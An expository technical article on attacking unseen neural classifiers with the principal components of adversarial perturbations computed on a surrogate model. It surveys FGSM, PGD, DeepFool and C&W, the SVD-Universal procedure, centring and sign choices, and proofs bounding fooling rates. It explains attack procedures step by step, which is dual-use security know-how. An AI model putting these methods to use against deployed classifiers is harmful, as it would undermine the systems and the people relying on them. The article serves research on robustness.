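# Principal Components of White-Box Adversarial Perturbations as a Subspace for Attacking Unseen Models

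## Adversarial perturbations, unseen models and principal components

Neural networks that classify images, speech or radio signals can fail on inputs that differ only slightly from ones they classify correctly. An attacker who can read a network's weights can compute these small differences, called adversarial perturbations, one input at a time. Perturbations for many different inputs have directions in common, and principal component analysis (PCA) can extract the few they share most. The attacker can then try those directions against another network whose internals are hidden. Researchers have built such attacks on radio receivers and image classifiers since 2018, but it is less clear why they work. The two networks may share particular weaknesses that the extracted directions capture, or the directions may be little more than smooth patterns that disturb most image classifiers and that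 an attacker could write down without inspecting any network.

### Perturbations and their size

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) for images altered almost imperceptibly so that a network misclassifies them. A network receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. This list is a point x in a space with one dimension per number, and a perturbation δ is the vector from x to the altered image x + δ. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives x + δ any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand.

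Most of the literature defines a "small" perturbation using one of two norms, or measures of length. The l2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so limiting it restricts how much each pixel can change but not how many pixels can change. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, allowed an l2 norm of 2,000 or an l-infinity norm of 10. Their images had average norms of about 50,000 and 250, respectively, so each limit was about 4% of the average. Neither norm matches human vision exactly. Carlini and Wagner (2016) used both in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* and declined to name a best norm.

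To find a damaging δ, the attacker needs to know in which direction to change the input. Training a network means reducing its loss, a number that is small when the network gives the correct label high confidence and large when it does not. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives the rate at which the loss rises as each coordinate increases. It points in the direction that raises the loss fastest for a short step of given l2 length. Under an l-infinity limit, the best short step instead moves every coordinate by the full allowance, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry.

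That signed step is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* also gives a simple account of why such tiny changes do so much harm. If a unit computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average magnitude m, shifting each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by ε × m × n. The effect therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though no input changes by more than ε.

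Three other white-box attacks recur in the literature:

- Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats small gradient steps and, after each one, moves the result back inside the size limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it both to attack networks and for adversarial training, in which a network learns from perturbed inputs so as to resist them.
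- DeepFool, from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, looks for the shortest perturbation that changes the label. It treats the classifier as if it were linear around the current point, steps to the nearest decision boundary (the surface where the label changes), and repeats until the label flips.
- The C&W attack of Carlini and Wagner minimises the perturbation's length plus a penalty that stays positive until the network outputs the label the attacker wants.

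An FGSM perturbation has the same magnitude in nearly every coordinate, whereas a DeepFool perturbation is almost perpendicular to the nearest decision boundary and so indicates that boundary's orientation. PCA may therefore give different directions for FGSM perturbations than for DeepFool perturbations.

### What the attacker can see

All of these attacks assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the model's architecture, weights and gradients. Companies that sell predictions over the internet rarely share these, and an attacker without them has only black-box access. In *BlackboxBench*, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) sort 59 published black-box attacks by how much access they need. A transfer-based attack works offline and sends the victim model nothing until the adversarial input is finished. A score-based attack sends trial inputs, called queries, and receives the model's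 confidence in each label. A decision-based attack also sends queries but receives only the top label. This is the most realistic assumption for many commercial services, but also the hardest to work with, because most small changes to an input don't change the label and so give the attacker no information. In *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out that sending many queries costs money on a paid service and may set off its intrusion alarms.

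An attacker who cannot query the target model needs a surrogate, a model they can inspect fully. A perturbation transfers if it was computed on the surrogate and also causes an error on the target. Szegedy and colleagues reported transfer in the 2013 paper that named adversarial examples, between networks with different numbers of layers and even between networks trained on separate halves of a dataset. However, according to the overview *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an attacker who trains a surrogate on independent data relies partly on luck. An attacker who can query the target does better by training the surrogate to imitate its answers.

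Transfer between models is separate from transfer between inputs. A universal perturbation is a single fixed δ that makes a model err on many inputs, so the attacker need not know the image beforehand. Its success is usually measured by the fooling rate, the share of inputs whose predicted label changes when the perturbation is added. An image that the model already misclassified therefore counts as fooled if its predicted label changes, even though the original prediction was wrong. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues described their perturbations as "doubly universal" because they transferred, to some extent, to other images and other networks. An attack that collects directions from one model and adds them to unseen inputs of another needs both kinds of transfer.

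### Why the number of dimensions matters

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, has 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528 coordinates. This large number is not a problem with white-box access, because one backward pass through the network gives the whole gradient. An attacker who sees only the predicted labels has to estimate the gradient. The attacker usually starts from an image on the decision boundary, adds small random perturbations, and checks which side of the boundary each result falls on. Flipping the sign of the perturbations that land on one side and then averaging them all gives a rough estimate of the gradient.

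The accuracy of the gradient estimate depends on the number of dimensions. Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *QEBA*, calculated the expected cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. With 100 queries in 150,528 dimensions, it is about 0.02. The similarity grows with the square root of the ratio of queries to dimensions, so doubling it takes four times as many queries.

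The same formula suggests searching fewer dimensions. If the attacker draws random directions only from a subspace, the set of all combinations of a few chosen directions, each query contributes more to the gradient estimate. But the estimate can then recover only the part of the gradient that lies inside the subspace. The length of that part, divided by the gradient's full length, is the overlap ρ. It multiplies the similarity between the estimate and the gradient, so it determines whether the restriction helps. For a subspace of n directions picked at random out of m, ρ is about √(n/m), which cancels the gain from searching fewer dimensions almost exactly. If the subspace is perpendicular to the gradient, moving within it brings the input no closer to the boundary, as Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022) note in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*. A small subspace therefore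 helps only if the attacker can choose, before sending any queries, one that the target's gradients tend to lie in.

### Principal component analysis

PCA finds the lines that best fit a set of arrows. Here the arrows all start from the same point and have length one, and each gives the direction of a perturbation for a different input. The first principal component is the line through that point that maximizes the average squared length of the arrows' projections onto it. The second is the best line among those perpendicular to the first, the third is the best among those perpendicular to both, and so on.

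Suppose three arrows of length 1 on a flat map point 20 degrees north of east, 20 degrees south of east, and due west. The first principal component is the east–west line, and the arrows' average squared projection onto it is 0.92. The north–south line accounts for the remaining 0.08. The westward arrow counts fully towards the first component, although it points the opposite way to the other two, because squaring removes the sign. In a plain average, the arrows would largely cancel, leaving an arrow only 0.29 long. PCA can therefore find an axis that the arrows share even when some point in opposite directions along it. This is useful for an attacker but slightly awkward, because the component's sign is arbitrary, and adding the component to an image is a different attack from subtracting it.

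In symbols, let u₁, …, u_N be the unit-length perturbations, written as columns, and let v be a candidate direction, also of length one. The average squared shadow is vᵀMv, where

M = (1/N)(u₁u₁ᵀ + … + u_N u_Nᵀ)

is the second-moment matrix of the perturbations. An eigenvector of M is a direction that M stretches or shrinks without turning, Mv = λv, and the factor λ is its eigenvalue. The v that makes vᵀMv largest is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, and the maximum is that eigenvalue. So the top eigenvalue is the average squared alignment of the perturbations with the first component. It equals 1 if they all lie on one line. The eigenvalues add up to 1, which means that a few large ones at the head of the list leave little for all the remaining directions.

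The top eigenvalue, λ, can be misleading when there are few perturbations. N perturbations span at most N dimensions, so λ is at least 1/N even if they are unrelated. With 50 perturbations, λ is at least 0.02, which is thousands of times the 1/150,528 it would be if they were spread evenly over all pixel directions. A fair baseline is the value of λ for the same number of random vectors.

For an image classifier, M would have more than 22 billion entries, so software usually works directly on the perturbation matrix X, which has one perturbation per row. The singular value decomposition of X is UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U and of V are mutually perpendicular unit vectors and Σ contains the singular values, which are non-negative and in descending order. The columns of V are the principal components, and each eigenvalue of M is the square of a singular value divided by N. Sadeghi and Larsson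 (2018) use this form of the decomposition in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*. Their algorithm omits the first step of textbook PCA, which subtracts the average perturbation from every row and so turns M into a covariance matrix.

An eigenvalue measures only how closely the perturbations agree in direction. Two inputs can have parallel perturbations even if one is close to a decision boundary and the other is far from it, in which case a perturbation of a given size changes only the first input's label. High eigenvalues make a high fooling rate more likely but do not guarantee one, even on the surrogate.

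### From surrogate to target

The attacker computes a perturbation on the surrogate for each of many inputs, stacks these into a perturbation matrix, and keeps the first few principal components. The attacker can then scale the first component to the permitted size and add it to every input to the target, which requires no queries. Alternatively, the attacker can run a query-based attack on the target that tries only perturbations in the subspace spanned by the components. *Spanning Attack* (2020) calls any attack whose perturbations stay within a subspace fixed beforehand a "subspace attack". Dohmatob and colleagues treat both uses as one family, with universal perturbations as the one-dimensional case.

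The idea began in 2016, when Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried to explain why universal perturbations exist. They collected normal vectors to one network's decision boundary near many images and computed the singular values. In 2018, Sadeghi and Larsson used the first principal component itself as the perturbation to attack a network that identifies the modulation scheme of a radio signal, and they computed it from a surrogate with a different architecture. In 2020, Li and colleagues applied the idea to query-efficient attacks on image classifiers, drawing the random directions of a label-only attack from the principal components of a surrogate's gradients. They also tried two subspaces that need no surrogate, one built from enlarged low-resolution patterns and the other from low-frequency waves. Because these two bases are fixed without data or access to any model, they are the natural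 baseline for measuring how much white-box access adds. *Spanning Attack*, also from 2020, uses unlabelled data to select its subspace.

In 2021 Shi, Yang and colleagues, in *Energy Attack*, cut the surrogate's perturbations into small square patches and ran PCA on the patches. Their score-based attack draws patches at random, with probabilities proportional to the eigenvalues, and tiles them across the image. In April 2026 Liu and colleagues borrowed from low-rank adaptation, which makes fine-tuning large language models more efficient by confining the weight updates to a few dimensions. They restrict perturbations in the same way, in both score-based and label-only attacks. Instead of PCA, they use a related method to find the subspace, an autoencoder, which is a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its inputs, and they train it on a surrogate's gradients.

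## How the components are computed and turned into perturbations

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020), in *Universalization of Any Adversarial Attack using Very Few Test Examples*, give the shortest version of the procedure. They call it SVD-Universal, after the singular value decomposition (SVD), and keep only the first component. An attacker who wants k components would do the following:

1. Choose N inputs.
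2. For each input, compute an adversarial perturbation on the surrogate, or simply the gradient of the surrogate's loss.
3. Divide each of these vectors by its l2 norm, so that all of them have length one.
4. Stack them as the rows of the perturbation matrix X.
5. Compute the SVD of X and keep the first k principal components.

After the last step, the attacker no longer needs the surrogate. N can be small. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Kamath and colleagues found that components from 64 images worked as well as components from 1,024. The inputs also need not resemble the ones the target will receive. Liu and colleagues, who collect gradients in the same way but replace PCA with an autoencoder, used photographs of faces to prepare attacks on bird species classifiers.

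### What goes into the rows

Computing a DeepFool perturbation takes several backward passes, while a loss gradient takes only one, but the attacker knows that the DeepFool perturbation changes the label. Kamath and colleagues ran SVD-Universal on gradients, FGSM perturbations and DeepFool perturbations from the same network, then measured how often the first component of each type fooled that network. At a norm of 64, about 14% of the average image's norm, the gradient component fooled the image classifier VGG19 on 38% of images, the DeepFool component on 33% and the FGSM component on 30%. On two other classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet50, the DeepFool component did slightly better than the gradient component. The FGSM component did worst on all three networks at all three norms tested, probably because FGSM discards information about which pixels matter most. The gradient and DeepFool components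 are concentrated in a few regions of the image, while the FGSM component is more spread out.

Scaling the rows to length one gives every input equal weight in the result. Without scaling, a row's weight is proportional to its squared length, so a gradient ten times as long as another counts a hundred times as much. With the usual cross-entropy loss, gradients tend to be short where the network is confident and correct, so unscaled rows favour inputs that are difficult for the network. However, scaling also gives a tiny, noisy gradient as much influence as a large, clear one. Liu and colleagues deal with noise separately. They multiply each gradient by an attribution map, which estimates how much each pixel contributed to the surrogate's decision, and train their autoencoder on both the original and the masked gradients.

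An attacker with several surrogates must also decide when to combine their gradients. Li and colleagues averaged the gradients of five image classifiers for each image, then ran PCA on the averages, with one row per image, so gradients that point in opposite directions cancel before the SVD. *Harmonizing Intra-coherence and Inter-divergence in Ensemble Attacks for Adversarial Transferability* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead stacks the surrogates' gradients for a single image, with one row per surrogate and no scaling. The first component is then the direction those gradients share most, and the attacker must recompute it for each image.

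In *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications* (Ho, Lang and colleagues, 2026), each row is a universal perturbation for a different surrogate. The target is a radio link in which neural networks encode and decode the messages. A genetic algorithm first searches for the perturbation that causes the most errors on each surrogate, and the SVD then finds the direction that these perturbations have most in common. When the signal was 14 decibels above the noise, the target decoded 0.05% of messages wrongly under an attack prepared on 4 surrogates, and 1.4% under an attack prepared on either 10 or 14. This increase in errors can't be credited to the SVD alone because, as Ho and colleagues point out, adding surrogates also changes the genetic search, during which the surrogates exchange candidate perturbations. The signals have at most 22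 real coordinates, so a handful of rows covers much of the space, which isn't true of photographs.

Rows can also be smaller than a whole input. Shi and colleagues use one row for each small square patch of a perturbation. A patch of 5 by 5 pixels in three colours has only 75 coordinates, and a 224 by 224 image contains 1,936 such patches without overlap, so even a few images supply far more rows than dimensions. The attacker can add each patch's contribution to a 75-by-75 matrix as the patch is processed, without storing the perturbations. The components can also be used on targets whose input images differ in size from the surrogate's. But the attacker loses any pattern larger than a patch, and all information about where in the image a pattern occurred.

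### Exact and randomised decompositions

For a few dozen perturbations, the exact SVD takes little compute even in 150,528 dimensions, because the components can be computed from the N × N matrix XXᵀ. This matrix has the same non-zero eigenvalues as XᵀX. If u is an eigenvector of XXᵀ with a non-zero eigenvalue, then Xᵀu, scaled to length one, is a principal component. Every component is therefore a weighted sum of the perturbations the attacker collected.

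Li and colleagues computed gradients for 280,000 images, giving a matrix of about 42 billion entries, which they stored row by row because it might not fit in memory. They used a randomised method from Halko, Martinsson and Tropp (2009), in *Finding structure with randomness*. The method multiplies X by a random matrix with slightly more than k columns and finds a set Q of perpendicular unit vectors that spans the result. An exact SVD of QᵀX, which has only as many rows as Q has vectors, then gives close approximations to the first k components of X.

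According to Halko and colleagues, 5 or 10 columns more than k are often enough for excellent results. The number of arithmetic operations in the randomised method grows with the logarithm of k, rather than with k itself as in standard methods. For data too large for fast memory, the number of passes over the data matters more. The randomised method needs a small fixed number of passes, while standard methods need a number proportional to k. Li and colleagues wanted 9,408 components, so the randomised method saved them many passes. They suspected a different source of error, which was that 280,000 gradients were too few to identify the best components of a space with 150,528 dimensions.

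### Centring and sign

The procedure above omits centring, the step of textbook PCA that subtracts the average row. A small example shows what difference this makes. Take four perturbations of an input with three coordinates, each of length one:

(0.8, 0.6, 0), (0.8, −0.6, 0), (−0.8, 0, 0.6), (0.8, 0, 0.6).

Their second-moment matrix M is diagonal, with entries 0.64, 0.18 and 0.18. These entries are its eigenvalues, so the first component is (1, 0, 0).

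The average of the four perturbations is m = (0.4, 0, 0.3). Kim and You (2023), in *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data*, use the identity that links the two versions of PCA. Divided by the number of rows, it says that the covariance matrix equals M − mmᵀ. Here that gives

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0 | −0.12 |
| 0 | 0.18 | 0 |
| −0.12 | 0 | 0.09 |

Its largest eigenvalue is about 0.51, with eigenvector (0.96, 0, −0.27). Centring tilts the first component by about 16 degrees and slightly lowers the perturbations' average squared alignment with it, from 0.64 to 0.61.

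The loss from centring can be much larger. If all the perturbations pointed the same way, their average would be the direction the attacker wants, and subtracting it would leave a matrix of zeros. Centring would change nothing if every perturbation were matched by another pointing the opposite way, because the average would be zero. Real perturbations fall between these extremes. Kim and You prove that the first component is the same with and without centring if the first centred component is parallel to the average. *Capturing the Denoising Effect of PCA via Compression Ratio* (2022) reports that, in practice, the first uncentred component is almost parallel to the average. If that also holds for a set of perturbations, and the perturbations vary mainly in other directions, centring removes the component that a universal attack needs.

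Researchers can easily centre their data by accident. Kim and You note that R's covariance function subtracts the average automatically, whereas anyone who computes an SVD has to subtract it explicitly. The term "covariance matrix" doesn't guarantee centring either, since Shi and colleagues use it for a matrix whose formula has no centring step.

The component's arbitrary sign is a separate problem. If the four perturbations in the example are loss gradients, a small step along (1, 0, 0) raises the loss on the first, second and fourth inputs but lowers it on the third, whose perturbation points the opposite way. The attacker can choose the sign that agrees with the average perturbation (here, positive), or try both signs on the surrogate and keep the one with the higher fooling rate. Sadeghi and Larsson's algorithm multiplies the component by the permitted norm without doing either. Kamath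 and colleagues write a ± in front of the universal perturbation in their theorem, which leaves the choice open.

For some classifiers, neither sign gives a high fooling rate. One example is a binary linear classifier that assigns half of all inputs to each class. The shortest perturbation that changes an input's class is perpendicular to the decision boundary, so all the perturbations lie on one line and the top eigenvalue is 1. But inputs on opposite sides of the boundary need opposite perturbations. A fixed perturbation can move inputs across the boundary in only one direction, so its fooling rate cannot exceed 50%, however large it is.

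Suppose the attacker uses the component from the example, (1, 0, 0), on a linear target whose boundary has the unit normal (0.6, 0.8, 0). The shortest route from an input to the boundary follows the normal. A step of length one along the component moves the input only 0.6 towards the boundary, so crossing it takes 1/0.6 = 1.67 times the shortest distance if the sign is right. With the wrong sign, the input moves away from the boundary and never crosses it. The centred component would take 1.73 times the shortest distance, and the average perturbation, scaled to length one, 2.08 times.

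### From components to an attack

The simplest use of the components is to scale the first one to the permitted size and add it to every input. Under an l2 limit, the attacker multiplies the unit-length component by the limit. Under an l-infinity limit, the attacker can rescale the component until its largest entry in absolute value reaches the limit, which preserves the direction but leaves most entries well below the limit. Alternatively, the attacker can set every entry to plus or minus the limit according to its sign, which uses the whole allowance but changes the direction. If the component's entries are roughly normally distributed, the direction changes by about 37 degrees, and the result usually lies outside the perturbation subspace.

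An attacker can also combine several components into one perturbation, with weights drawn at random or optimised on the surrogate. Optimising k weights is a much smaller problem than optimising every pixel. Ma and colleagues instead multiply each component by its singular value, add up the results and take the sign of each entry. They then use the perturbed image to set the weight of each surrogate's gradient in the rest of the attack.

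The arbitrary signs matter more when the weights are fixed and positive, because reversing one component changes the direction of the whole sum. In the worked example, the first two singular values are 1.6 and 0.85. With (0, 1, 0) as the second component, the weighted sum is (1.6, 0.85, 0) or (1.6, −0.85, 0), depending on which sign the software returns. For the linear target above, and before taking the sign of each entry, moving along the first sum reaches the boundary at 1.1 times the shortest distance, while moving along the second reaches it at 6.4 times. An attacker who optimises the weights avoids this problem, since a weight can be negative.

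The third use is to confine a query-based attack on the target to the components' span. Li and colleagues make each random trial direction by combining the k components with random weights drawn from a sphere. All k components contribute equally on average, so only the subspace they span matters, not their order or signs. Shi and colleagues do use the eigenvalues, to set the probability of drawing each patch. They give each patch a random sign and keep a change only if it raises the target's loss, so the sign they keep depends on the target's response. Liu and colleagues pass a short random vector through the autoencoder's decoder. They call the set of outputs a subspace, but it is generally a curved surface because a decoder is usually nonlinear.

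The best number of components, k, depends on how they are used. Adding the first component to every input requires only k = 1. In a label-only attack, the accuracy of the gradient estimate depends on the overlap ρ divided by the square root of k. An extra component never reduces ρ, but it makes the estimate less accurate if it raises ρ too little to offset the larger k.

The surrogate's eigenvalues are only a rough guide to which components will help. In the worked example, ρ/√k is 0.6 for the first component alone. The second and third eigenvalues are equal, so any direction perpendicular to the first component is an equally valid second one. If the software returns (0, 1, 0), the subspace contains the target's normal and the ratio rises to 0.71. If it returns (0, 0, 1), the overlap stays at 0.6 and the ratio falls to 0.42. The attacker can't tell from the surrogate's perturbations which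 of the two is better.

Ma and colleagues keep the smallest number of components whose singular values make up a preset share of the total. They describe this as a share of the variance, but variance corresponds to the squares of the singular values. The first component in the example accounts for 64% of the sum of squares but only 49% of the sum of singular values, so their rule tends to keep more components than one based on variance would. Li and colleagues chose 9,408 components, a sixteenth of the full dimension, to match their two data-free bases, which start from patterns of 56 by 56 pixels in three colours (3 × 56 × 56 = 9,408). Because the subspaces are the same size, any difference in their performance comes from their directions.

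### Two meanings of "low-rank"

Papers in this field often call adversarial perturbations "low-rank", but they apply the term to two different matrices. A matrix's rank is its number of nonzero singular values. The first matrix is the perturbation matrix X, which contains the perturbations of many images. If X is close to a low-rank matrix, these perturbations lie near one shared subspace, and an attacker can reuse its directions on new images. The second matrix is one colour channel of a single image's perturbation, laid out as a grid of pixels. If this matrix has low rank, a few row patterns and column patterns are enough to describe it.

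Savostianova, Zangrando and Tudisco (2024), in *Low-Rank Adversarial PGD Attack*, use the second meaning. They write each channel of the perturbation as the product of a tall, thin matrix and a short, wide one, and run a version of PGD on these two factors. On CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels, ordinary PGD reduced an undefended classifier's accuracy to 1.8%. The low-rank version, started from random factors, reduced it to 8% with a tenth of the full rank and to 2.5% with three tenths. This saves memory, but the method computes new factors for every image from the attacked model's gradients, so it gives an attacker no directions to reuse on other images.

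A low-rank perturbation matrix does not imply that each perturbation has low rank as a pixel grid, or the reverse. If every image has the same perturbation, a diagonal line of changed pixels, the perturbation matrix has rank one but the pixel grid has full rank. If each perturbation instead changes a single pixel, a different one for each image, every pixel grid has rank one, but the perturbations are all perpendicular to each other, so the perturbation matrix has full rank.

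Liu and colleagues use "low rank" in both senses. In their test for low rank, they took C&W perturbations of 1,000 images and kept only the largest 20% of each one's singular values. The truncated perturbations had a median l2 norm of 2.44, compared with 2.27 for the originals. Discarding singular values can only shorten a perturbation, so they presumably lengthened the truncated perturbations until they worked again. If so, a truncated perturbation needs to be only slightly larger to work, which is evidence about the rank of individual perturbations as pixel grids. Their attack, however, searches a set of directions learned from many images.

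Liu and colleagues also prove that if the classifier is linear near an input, the shortest perturbation is a combination of two rows of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the input. The Jacobian has one row per class, so for ImageNet the perturbation lies in a space of at most 1,000 dimensions out of 150,528. But the Jacobian changes from one input to the next, and the 1,000 dimensions may change with it, so the proof does not limit how many dimensions the perturbations of many images span together. It also does not limit the rank of a perturbation arranged as a pixel grid, because a row of the Jacobian can form a grid of any rank.

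## Proofs that a few directions can be enough

A high top eigenvalue doesn't guarantee a high fooling rate, so a proof that the first component fools a model also needs an assumption about the decision boundary. Several groups have proved such results since 2017, under different assumptions. Nearly all of these results concern a single model.

### From the top eigenvalue to a fooling rate

Kamath and colleagues assume that each perturbation A(x) moves its input x exactly to the decision boundary, and that the boundary there is a plane perpendicular to A(x). Every point beyond this plane then gets a different label from x. Under this half-space assumption, a step from x changes the label if it goes at least as far in the direction of A(x) as A(x) does, however far it also moves sideways.

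Their Theorem 1 is about the first component v, scaled to length ε/δ. Here ε is the length of the longest perturbation for any input, and δ is a threshold (not a perturbation) that can take any value between 0 and √λ. The theorem states that the fooling rate of the scaled component is lower than that of the original attack by at most

(1 − λ) / (1 − δ²).

Call an input "covered" if the cosine of the angle between its perturbation and v has absolute value at least δ. The top eigenvalue λ is the average squared cosine, which is at most 1 for covered inputs and at most δ² for the others. If p is the share of covered inputs, then λ ≤ p + δ²(1 − p), so the uncovered share, 1 − p, is at most (1 − λ)/(1 − δ²). A step of length ε/δ along v moves a covered input at least ε in the direction of A(x), so it reaches or crosses the plane.

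If λ = 0.9 and δ = 0.5, the loss is at most 0.1/0.75, or 13 percentage points, for a perturbation twice as long as the longest original one. If λ = 0.05 and δ = 0.2, the perturbation is five times as long and the bound on the loss is 99 points, which guarantees almost nothing. Lengthening the perturbation further helps little, because the bound falls only to 1 − λ as δ approaches 0. The guaranteed fooling rate therefore never exceeds λ.

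Long perturbations also make the half-space assumption less plausible. Kamath and colleagues call it reasonable in a small neighbourhood of the input, but when δ = 0.2, a step of length 5 along v may move only 1 towards the boundary and 4.9 parallel to it, and the boundary must not curve away over that distance. The assumption suits DeepFool better than FGSM because DeepFool perturbations end near the boundary and are almost perpendicular to it. But DeepFool perturbations vary in length, and one input far from the boundary raises ε for all the others.

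The proof also has a gap where it chooses the sign. The theorem writes the universal perturbation as ±(ε/δ)v. For each covered input, either adding or subtracting the scaled component crosses the plane, but the sign that works depends on the input. An attacker who adds one fixed vector must use the same sign for every input. At least one sign works on each covered input where the original attack succeeds, so the better sign is guaranteed to work on only half of these inputs. With λ = 0.9, δ = 0.5 and an original attack that always succeeds, the guarantee for a fixed vector is therefore 43% rather than 87%.

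The eigenvalue λ alone can't guarantee that a vector with a fixed sign fools more than half of inputs. The balanced linear classifier described earlier has λ = 1, yet neither sign fools it on more than 50% of inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, distinguish universal directions from universal vectors. A universal direction changes the label of most inputs if the attacker can choose whether to add or subtract it for each input, while a universal vector does so when the attacker only adds it. Theorem 1 proves that a universal direction exists. The theorem could account for the 38% fooling rate that Kamath and colleagues measured on VGG19 with a fixed vector only if λ were above 0.76.

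### How many perturbations the attacker needs

Theorem 1 uses the first component for the whole distribution of inputs, whereas an attacker has only a sample. In their Theorem 2, Kamath and colleagues show that a sample is enough if its size is proportional to

r × log d / t²,

where d is the number of input coordinates and t is the permitted error in the second-moment matrix M, as a fraction of λ. The remaining factor, r, is the intrinsic dimension, which is the sum of M's eigenvalues divided by the largest. Because the eigenvalues add up to 1, r is simply 1/λ. It is 1.1 if λ = 0.9 and 20 if λ = 0.05.

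The number of coordinates matters little, since only its logarithm enters the formula. A 224 by 224 colour image has 49 times as many coordinates as a CIFAR-10 image, but the formula requires only 1.5 times as many perturbations.

The proof first uses a concentration inequality to show that the sample's second-moment matrix is close to M. It then applies the Davis–Kahan theorem, which bounds how far eigenvectors turn when a matrix changes slightly. This step requires a gap between the first two eigenvalues, because if they are nearly equal, a small change in the sample can turn the component through a large angle. If the gap is γ × λ, the sample's component differs from the true one by at most t/γ, up to a constant.

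Suppose an attacker wants to be within about 29 degrees of the true component for 224 by 224 images. If λ = 0.9, the second eigenvalue is at most 0.1, and the formula gives a sample size of at most 67 perturbations times a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. If the first two eigenvalues are 0.05 and 0.04, it gives about 24,000 times the same constant. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is weaker than their experimental results, in which 64 images were enough. The bound assumes that the sample comes from the same distribution as the inputs under attack, and that all the perturbations come from the same model.

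### What the Jacobian implies

Both theorems take the agreement between perturbations as given. Liu and colleagues instead try to derive a low dimension from the structure of the classifier, which computes one score for each of C classes. Let m be the difference between the highest score and the second highest at input x, and let w be the difference between the corresponding rows of the Jacobian. If the classifier is linear near x, a perturbation changes the label once its inner product with w reaches m. The shortest perturbation that does so is

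(m / ‖w‖²) w,

which has length m/‖w‖ and lies in the Jacobian's row space, the set of all combinations of its C rows.

The class with the second-highest score doesn't always have the nearest boundary. If its score is 1 below the top and ‖w‖ = 1, reaching its boundary takes a step of length 1. A third class could be 2 below the top but have ‖w‖ = 4, so a step of length 0.5 reaches its boundary. The conclusion still holds, because the shorter step is also a combination of two rows.

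For a single input, however, this conclusion is of little use, since any one perturbation lies on a line. A limit of C dimensions helps an attacker only if many inputs share the same row space. This happens when the classifier is linear everywhere, because its Jacobian is constant. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that the normals to a linear classifier's boundaries span exactly C − 1 dimensions. In a deep network, the row space can change with the input.

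Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, study L-layer ReLU networks, whose units output zero when their input is negative. They write the network's output as an affine map that is the same for every input plus a correction of rank at most L − 1. The correction's directions depend on which units are active, so Johnson and Rim recompute them for each input. To test whether adversarial perturbations lie in these directions, they removed the directions from perturbations on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Attack success fell from 28% to 9%, compared with 25% when they removed a random subspace of the same dimension. A few directions can therefore account for most of an attack's success at each input, but they can differ from one input to another.

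The row space can change even during an attack on one image. Liu and colleagues extend their argument to PGD and the C&W attack by noting that every gradient is a combination of rows of the Jacobian at the current point, but that point moves during the attack. After ten steps on an ImageNet classifier, the perturbation is a sum of vectors from ten spaces of up to 1,000 dimensions each, which together can span 10,000 dimensions.

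FGSM and the l-infinity version of PGD also take the sign of each gradient entry, and the result usually lies outside the row space. Suppose the row space is the plane of all vectors (a, b, a + b). It contains (2, 1, 3), (2, −1, 1) and (1, −2, −1). Their signs are (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1) and (1, −1, −1), which span all three dimensions. Taking signs can therefore turn a low-dimensional set of gradients into a full-dimensional set of perturbations.

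Finally, C isn't always small. Even if every ImageNet photograph had the same row space, perturbations spread evenly over its 1,000 dimensions would have a top eigenvalue of only 0.001, and the fooling rate that Theorem 1 of Kamath and colleagues guarantees would be at most 0.1%. A shared space of that size could still help an attacker who sends queries, since it would have far fewer dimensions than the 9,408 that Li and colleagues searched.

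### Conditions for a subspace to work

Dohmatob and colleagues start from an arbitrary subspace and prove how often an attacker confined to it can succeed. Their classifier has two classes and assigns the positive class when a function f is above zero. The attacker wants to push positive inputs below zero with a perturbation of length at most ε. Their result depends on four quantities:

- The overlap between the subspace and the gradient of f must be at least α for most inputs. They call such a subspace "adversarially viable".
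- The margin, f(x) divided by the length of its gradient, must be small for many inputs. For a linear classifier, it is the distance to the boundary.
- The gradient must have length at least β for most inputs.
- The gradient must be steady, changing by at most θ over the distance that the perturbation covers.

The fooling rate is then at least the share of inputs whose margin is below (α − θ/β)ε, minus the shares that fail the overlap and gradient-length conditions. Suppose each condition fails on 5% of inputs, α is 0.3, θ/β is 0.1 and ε is 10. If 80% of inputs have a margin below 2, the attack succeeds on at least 70%. With twice the overlap, a perturbation less than half the size would be enough, because the term for the gradient's unsteadiness, θ/β, is subtracted from α in both cases.

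An input counts toward this fooling rate if any permitted perturbation in the subspace fools the model, so the attacker may choose a different combination of components for each input. That fits a query-based attack, which adapts to each image, but the sign problem remains for a fixed vector.

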